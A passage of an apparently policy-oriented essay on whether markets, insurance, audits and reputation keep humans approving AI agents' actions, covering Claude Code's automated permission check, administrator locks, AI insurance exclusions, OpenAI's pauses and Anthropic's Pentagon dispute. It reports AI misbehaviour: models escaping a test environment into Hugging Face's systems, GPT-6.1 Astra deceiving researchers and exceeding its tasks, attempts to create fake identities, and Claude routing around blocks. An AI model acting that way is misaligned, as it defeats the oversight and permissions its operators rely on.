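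The switch came slightly late. According to Anthropic's changelog for the product, from 28 September new sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor started with the automated check "on every plan and provider", unless somebody had configured another mode. timwei gives the date as 25 September, but that day's change covered only sessions that ran through other companies' platforms or had usage reporting turned off. Large customers kept the approval step as the default for 45 extra days, about half a quarter in the market-share model.

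The short delay doesn't prove that large companies were indifferent, because Anthropic set it before most of them had a chance to respond. Some may have turned the automated check off since, and the number that have would be much better evidence of demand than the date of the switch.

Large customers have kept more of the approval step in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, most new tasks on the Enterprise plan still started in "Manually approve" mode in November. Employees also can't permanently approve tools that change things in connected apps unless their organisation allows it. But this may be another delay, because Anthropic announced in October that Enterprise administrators would get an email before the automated check became the default in its apps.

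One default moved back towards human approval. In late September, some unattended runs of Claude Code, such as overnight scripts, began using the automated check by default. Anthropic's *Permission modes* shows that a later version returned them to Manual mode. Since nobody is there to approve requests, the agent can take only the actions that the company using it has allowed in advance.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that engineers at Nuro, the self-driving vehicle company, hated approval prompts, but that skipping permissions altogether was too dangerous for security and legal reasons. One engineer built a prototype that automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person on Slack. He shelved it when Anthropic released its own automated check.

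Out of caution, the company had settled on a compromise that still sent sensitive cases to a person. Anthropic's product addressed the same concerns with less human involvement, since Claude often responds to a block by finding another route. Nuro's engineers, however, kept firm bans on the most dangerous commands, and an engineer at the payroll company Gusto still checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. But Anthropic chose these customers to promote the feature, so we can't tell from them how often companies refuse it.

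### What administrators can lock

Administrators can still bring the approval step back. To enforce it, they have to remove the other modes as well as set a default, because employees can change modes during a session.

| Administrator's setting | What it ensures | What it can't ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Start in Manual mode | New sessions begin with approval prompts | That developers stay in that mode |
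| Turn off the automated check | It can't approve actions in the developer's place | That developers read the prompts |
| Turn off bypass mode | Developers can't skip all the checks | That a person reviews actions, if the automated check is still available |
| Add an "ask" rule, for example before code leaves the developer's machine | A prompt appears even when the automated check is on | That the rule matches every form of the command |
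| Add a "deny" rule | Neither the user nor the automated check can allow a matching command | That no other command does the same damage |

Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that an organisation can list actions for the automated check to block, but a developer's personal exceptions can override part of that list. An administrator who wants an absolute ban has to put it in the "deny" rules.

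GitHub offers a similar lock. In June, it announced in *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) that administrators could stop its Copilot coding tools from automatically skipping permission prompts, which users call "yolo mode". This was the first such control in GitHub's centrally managed settings. Two competing vendors now offer this kind of lock, which suggests that demand from company buyers keeps human approval available as an option, although the lock does nothing until an administrator turns it on.

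### Control moves to the employer

These settings let the company choose between an automated check and human approval. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, used them to make the automated check the default for all 550 employees. An administrator who worried about the check could just as easily have required human approval for all of them.

At the end of October, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that settings sent by an employer through its servers apply without an approval prompt. Employees previously had to approve some of these settings. The change makes sense for security, since rules are weaker if employees can decline them, but it removes an approval step and gives developers less say.

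Employers can also see more of how their employees use AI. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* describes event records that include the files an agent read and whether a person or the software approved each action. Enterprise administrators can retrieve session content too, even when the conversation is stored on an employee's own computer. A manager could use this information to find out that someone approves every action within two seconds, or simply to monitor employees.

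The public may be better protected when an employer locks approval steps in place than when employees choose whether to use them. A tired programmer can't turn off a locked step, and the company has more to lose from a serious mistake. But the employee can still be blamed. The Gusto engineer told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." That is fair when he chooses when to check by hand, but it would be less fair to a clerk whose employer had set the pace of approvals.

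### Do insurers ask for human control?

Insurers could encourage companies to supervise their AI systems well by charging lower premiums to those that do. So far, many have instead stopped covering AI. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August. Admitted insurers, which are licensed by the state, offered no replacement cover. The standard wording comes from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy forms for American insurers. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, found exclusions spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional mistakes.

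An exclusion can strengthen the case for human control, as long as the company knows about it. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss. An approval step costs $4,000 a year and halves that chance, so it prevents $5,000 of losses on average and is worth having. Whether the company keeps it depends on its insurance:

| Insurance | What the company expects to save with the approval step | Worth $4,000 to the company? |
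|---|---|---|
| Pays everything above $100,000, at a fixed premium | $500 | No |
| The same, with $4,500 off the premium for having the step | $5,000 | Yes |
| Excludes AI, and the company knows | $5,000 | Yes |
| Excludes AI, but the company thinks it has the first policy | $500 | No |

The last row may be common. In an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally said that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Her new company wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, so she has an interest in describing a gap. But John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, also warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if exclusions are too broad (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

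Companies may also struggle to tell which losses an exclusion covers. Lyons (2026) points out in *Arising Out of AI?* that AI already drafts marketing material and screens job applicants. An ordinary claim about a misleading advertisement could therefore turn into a dispute about whether AI caused it. A good audit trail would help settle such a dispute, though not always in the company's favour.

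The discount for good oversight, in the second row, would do the most to support approval steps, but it works only if the insurer can tell a careful clerk from a careless one. One start-up, Harbor, avoids this problem by doing the checking itself. It raised $10 million in October to monitor a company's AI agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor would lose money if its checks were poor, so it has a strong reason to make them work. But the checks are automated, and an insurer that trusts them has no particular reason to pay for a clerk as well.

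### Cheap logs and expensive approvals

Compliance is much more likely to preserve the audit trail than the approval step, because the audit trail costs far less. For the shop with 500 refunds a day, a year's log at 10 kilobytes per record comes to less than two gigabytes, which costs pennies a month to store. Writing the log doesn't delay any customer. Having clerks spend three minutes approving each refund costs $182,500 a year at $20 an hour.

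Suppose a company rule requires a clerk to approve every refund, and an auditor checks only that each refund has an approval. If clerks spend ten seconds per case, the cost falls to about $10,000. Careful and ten-second reviews both pass the audit, so the shop can save more than $170,000 a year by making approval a routine signature. The rule keeps the approval step on offer, on by default and in use, but gives the shop a large financial incentive to make it ineffective. A shop that fears losing $180 on each wrong refund has a reason to review cases more carefully, but the audit does not strengthen that reason.

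A log is useful only if somebody reads it. Anthropic warns that Cowork's event records don't replace audit logging for compliance. Its tool for retrieving sessions also goes back only 30 days for at least some work on employees' computers. A company that used Cowork for a high-risk purpose under the EU AI Act would have to copy those records elsewhere to keep them for six months.

The shop could afford to review a sample, though, since carefully checking one refund in a hundred would cost about $1,825 a year. If the agent wrongly paid one refund in 60, reviewers who caught every mistake in the sample would find about 30 a year, enough to notice that it keeps refunding coats that customers never returned. They couldn't stop those payments, but they could correct the agent or bring back approval for coat refunds. For small, reversible actions, this may be better control than having a clerk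 spend ten seconds on each case. Reviewing a sample afterward wouldn't prevent serious harm, such as a deleted database or a dangerous dose of medicine.

An auditor could use the same log to check whether the approval step works, if it recorded when the clerk opened each case and pressed "approve". The auditor would see at once that someone had approved 500 refunds in 83 minutes. A shop that saves $170,000 a year from quick approvals is unlikely to volunteer those times, but a regulator or a large buyer could ask for them at almost no cost.

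## Does reputation reward AI companies for restraint?

A company may keep a costly safeguard that no law or auditor requires because it expects customers to leave if they learn the safeguard is gone. In Dulleck and colleagues' laboratory market, letting buyers recognise sellers did little to make the sellers honest. But AI companies have far more to lose than the students in that experiment, and in 2026 two of the largest gave up time or sales, citing safety.

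### When a good name pays

Suppose a vendor could save $1 million a quarter by quietly dropping a safeguard. If people found out, the vendor would restore it, but by then it would have lost customers worth $2 million a quarter in profit. Let *k* be the saving, *L* the quarterly loss after discovery, *q* the chance of discovery in any quarter, and *r* the rate at which the vendor discounts future profit. A vendor that cares only about profit keeps the safeguard if

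*k* < *qL*/*r*

A permanent loss of $2 million a quarter, discounted at 5% a quarter, is equivalent to losing $40 million today. The safeguard then pays if the chance of discovery is above 2.5% a quarter. If customers forgive the vendor after a year, or if the vendor cares less about the future, the chance has to be much higher for the safeguard to pay.

| How long customers stay away | Discount rate per quarter | Loss in today's money | Chance of discovery needed |
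|---|---|---|---|
| For good | 5% | $40 million | 2.5% |
| For good | 20% | $10 million | 10% |
| One year | 5% | $7.1 million | 14% |
| One year | 20% | $5.2 million | 19% |

A vendor might use the 20% rate if it were short of cash, or if it expected a rival's next model to take its customers anyway. Reputation also can't protect a safeguard if customers buy only once, because they have no later purchases to withhold.

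An AI model's failures are often unlikely to be traced to the company that made it, since a customer who gets a bad answer from a travel site's assistant will blame the site and probably won't know whose model produced it. Outside testers can help. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that the AI Security Institute documented during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Two involved an OpenAI model, and most of the rest came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. But a buyer would need to know how much testing each model got before concluding anything from those counts.

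### OpenAI's delays

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested for hacking skills escaped from their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which added about 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored.

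According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI won't pass the cost of the monitoring on to customers. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a slowdown unnecessary. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but said market pressure would partly determine how long it lasted.

Customers don't seem to have punished OpenAI for the breach. By 11 September they were using its new GPT-6 Astra model so heavily that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The pause may have reassured them, or they may never have cared about the breach. Either way, a company that can't serve everyone who wants its current model loses less by delaying the next one.

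The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but OpenAI shelved it on 28 September after internal tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. It was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". She said it had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to balance against unauthorized behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

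Reputation should deter this sort of failure best, because users often notice when an agent opens apps without permission, know who sold it to them, and pay again every month. The decision fits that theory, as does OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update. But a company that simply thought the model was dangerous would have made the same decision. OpenAI may also have been thinking of the government, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

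The short delay ended in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. That month OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Nobody outside the company can tell how many sales it lost or how many customers it kept because of this.

### Anthropic's pledge and its refusal

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally and refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose. The two decisions affected its reputation in opposite ways.

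In November, the Center for AI Safety responded to the first decision by organising a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the organisers cited the dropped commitments. Within a week they counted more than 1,000 signatures. But signatures do a company little harm unless buyers, employees or investors act on them, and many of the people who know enough to criticise a pause policy aren't large customers.

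The Pentagon dispute directly harmed Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events using the court's opinion. Anthropic's contracts banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". It refused on 26 February. In March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and his department ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days.

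Anthropic sued, with mixed results. In August a judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion from the department's supply chain under a 2018 procurement law.

Open Magazine's *The Claude War* puts the lost contract at $200 million. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so Anthropic would need about 830,000 extra subscribers for a year to replace that revenue. Customers who chose Claude because of the refusal are much harder to count than a cancelled contract, because they may never say why they subscribed and Anthropic released new models over the same months, which could also have attracted subscribers.

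The dispute is also an imperfect test of the market. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains that the California judge left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, which is ordinary competition. But she blocked a wider campaign that ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it. Few customers have that kind of power, so most companies that refuse a buyer's demand risk losing only that buyer.

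Still, the customer in this case punished the vendor for keeping a safeguard, and the formula above accounts only for customers who punish a vendor for dropping one. A reputation for firm limits attracts some buyers and puts off others, and the buyers it puts off may have larger budgets.

### Cheap models that buyers can change

Many businesses choose AI models mainly for price and convenience. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a congressional report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The report named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. It found that companies adopt these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work.

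The chairmen who published the report consider the models a security risk and want to keep them out of federal contract work, so they have a reason to emphasise how far the models have spread. A list of well-known users doesn't show how much of their work the models do. But if even large companies with brands to protect choose a cheaper model despite such warnings, a developer probably can't charge much more for a safer reputation.

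Suppose a shop's refund agent costs $50,000 a year to run on a cautious American company's model and $10,000 on an open-weight one. The shop would pay the extra $40,000 only if the cautious company's model prevented at least that much in losses. If each wrong refund loses the shop $180, the model would have to prevent 223 a year. If the shop instead used the cheaper model and had a clerk approve its refunds, $40,000 would pay for 2,000 hours of the clerk's time at $20 an hour, enough for 40,000 three-minute reviews.

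A company that buys a cheap model isn't necessarily giving up human control, because the approval step is usually part of the software around the model, and the buyer can add it to any model. A company that can customise a model and run it on its own machines also has more control, since no vendor can suddenly change the defaults. Its employees and customers don't automatically get any of that control, and the company can retrain the model to ask no questions as easily as it can retrain it to ask more.

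### Safe for whom, and controlled by whom?

A reputation for safe models is different from a reputation for leaving users in charge, since an agent that rarely makes mistakes may still never consult anyone.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model exceeded its assigned tasks. That is partly a matter of user control, because an agent that exceeds its task takes a decision away from the person who set it. But a model could stay within its task without ever stopping for approval, and nobody reported that OpenAI wanted this one to stop more often.

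Anthropic's refusal had even less to do with leaving the user in charge. The ban on autonomous weapons was meant to keep people involved in decisions to kill, but it did so by limiting what the customer could decide, so anyone who admires Anthropic for the refusal admires it for overruling a user. Hegseth objected to a vendor choosing which lawful uses the military could make of its tools.

A reputation for safety can also conflict with a reputation for keeping users in control. When Anthropic replaced Claude Code's approval prompts with an automated check, it could cite evidence that the check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. That helps a reputation for safety, even though users now make fewer of the decisions. A vendor that kept the prompts to preserve user control would have had more accidents to explain.

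Reputation does little to protect user control when users get a decent result that someone else chose. The analysts in Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial mostly mistook the coding agent's preferences for their own, so they had no complaint that could have damaged the vendor's reputation.

Even well-informed observers see both good and bad in a company's conduct. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry closely, credits Anthropic with bold stands that required substantial sacrifice but finds some of its other actions deeply disappointing. He thinks people's opinion of the company depends on which parts of its conduct they care about most. A shop owner choosing an AI agent to handle refunds probably won't look that closely, and may take a company's stand on weapons as a sign that its product will ask before paying a refund.

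### Why the labs want an agreement

If restraint earned a company enough to make up for its costs, the company wouldn't need its rivals to join in. But in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI repeatedly asked its rivals to do so. Sam Altman, its chief executive, raised the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September. On 30 November he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would agree on the limits and go beyond each one only after demonstrating adequate safeguards.

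*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI argues cautious labs will fall behind without shared rules. The company said it had paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

A small example shows why a lab might want an agreement. Suppose each of two labs can pause, and each lab's pause reduces the expected cost of accidents by 4 for both, because an accident at one lab brings regulation to the whole industry and frightens its customers. A lab that pauses alone loses sales worth 10 to its rival but regains 4 from customers who value caution. The table gives one lab's gain or loss compared with neither lab pausing.

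| | Rival pauses | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Lab pauses | 8 | −2 |
| Lab carries on | 10 | 0 |

Both labs would be better off if both paused, but each gains 2 by carrying on, whatever the other does. If customers who value caution made up for more than 6 of the lost sales instead of 4, each lab would do better by pausing, even if the other didn't. OpenAI's request for shared rules suggests that it doesn't expect customers to make up for that much.

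In the example, reputation still covers 40% of the lost sales, and a cheaper form of restraint might pay for itself. OpenAI's request could also have other explanations. A leading company may like rules that make it harder for others to catch up, and a company whose customers reward caution may still want to restrain a rival whose customers don't.

The labs' behaviour fits the idea that restraint spreads without an agreement only when it requires little sacrifice. When OpenAI stopped some of its training in August, Anthropic did not follow. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores for how well its models predict text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that the scores gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Anthropic published its own scores about two weeks later.

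Pachocki wanted to base the limits partly on those scores. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's predictions of the next token are, where a token is a word or piece of a word. If the model gives each of two tokens a 50% chance, its perplexity is 2. Loss, the measure developers use in training, is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better for both.

Davidmanheim objects that the labs' scores aren't comparable, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one splits it into 150 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6, and a limit of 0.7 would stop only the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this.

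In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, offered to work on shared measures but pointed out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. According to his figures, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's scale of overall ability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

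Kaplan also warned that a lab could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He would also track a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

These objections matter because each lab in the example gains 2 by breaking the agreement. As with imitation control features, the penalty has to be larger when breaches are harder to notice, and a measure that is easy to manipulate would help labs hide them. Altman and Brockman's post doesn't specify a first limit, who would check compliance or any penalty. For now, a lab that broke such an agreement would risk little more than its reputation.

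The proposal also concerns how capable models become and whether developers can monitor them, not whether a product consults its users before acting. A refund agent could run on a model far below any capability limit the labs might agree on and still pay every claim without consulting a clerk.
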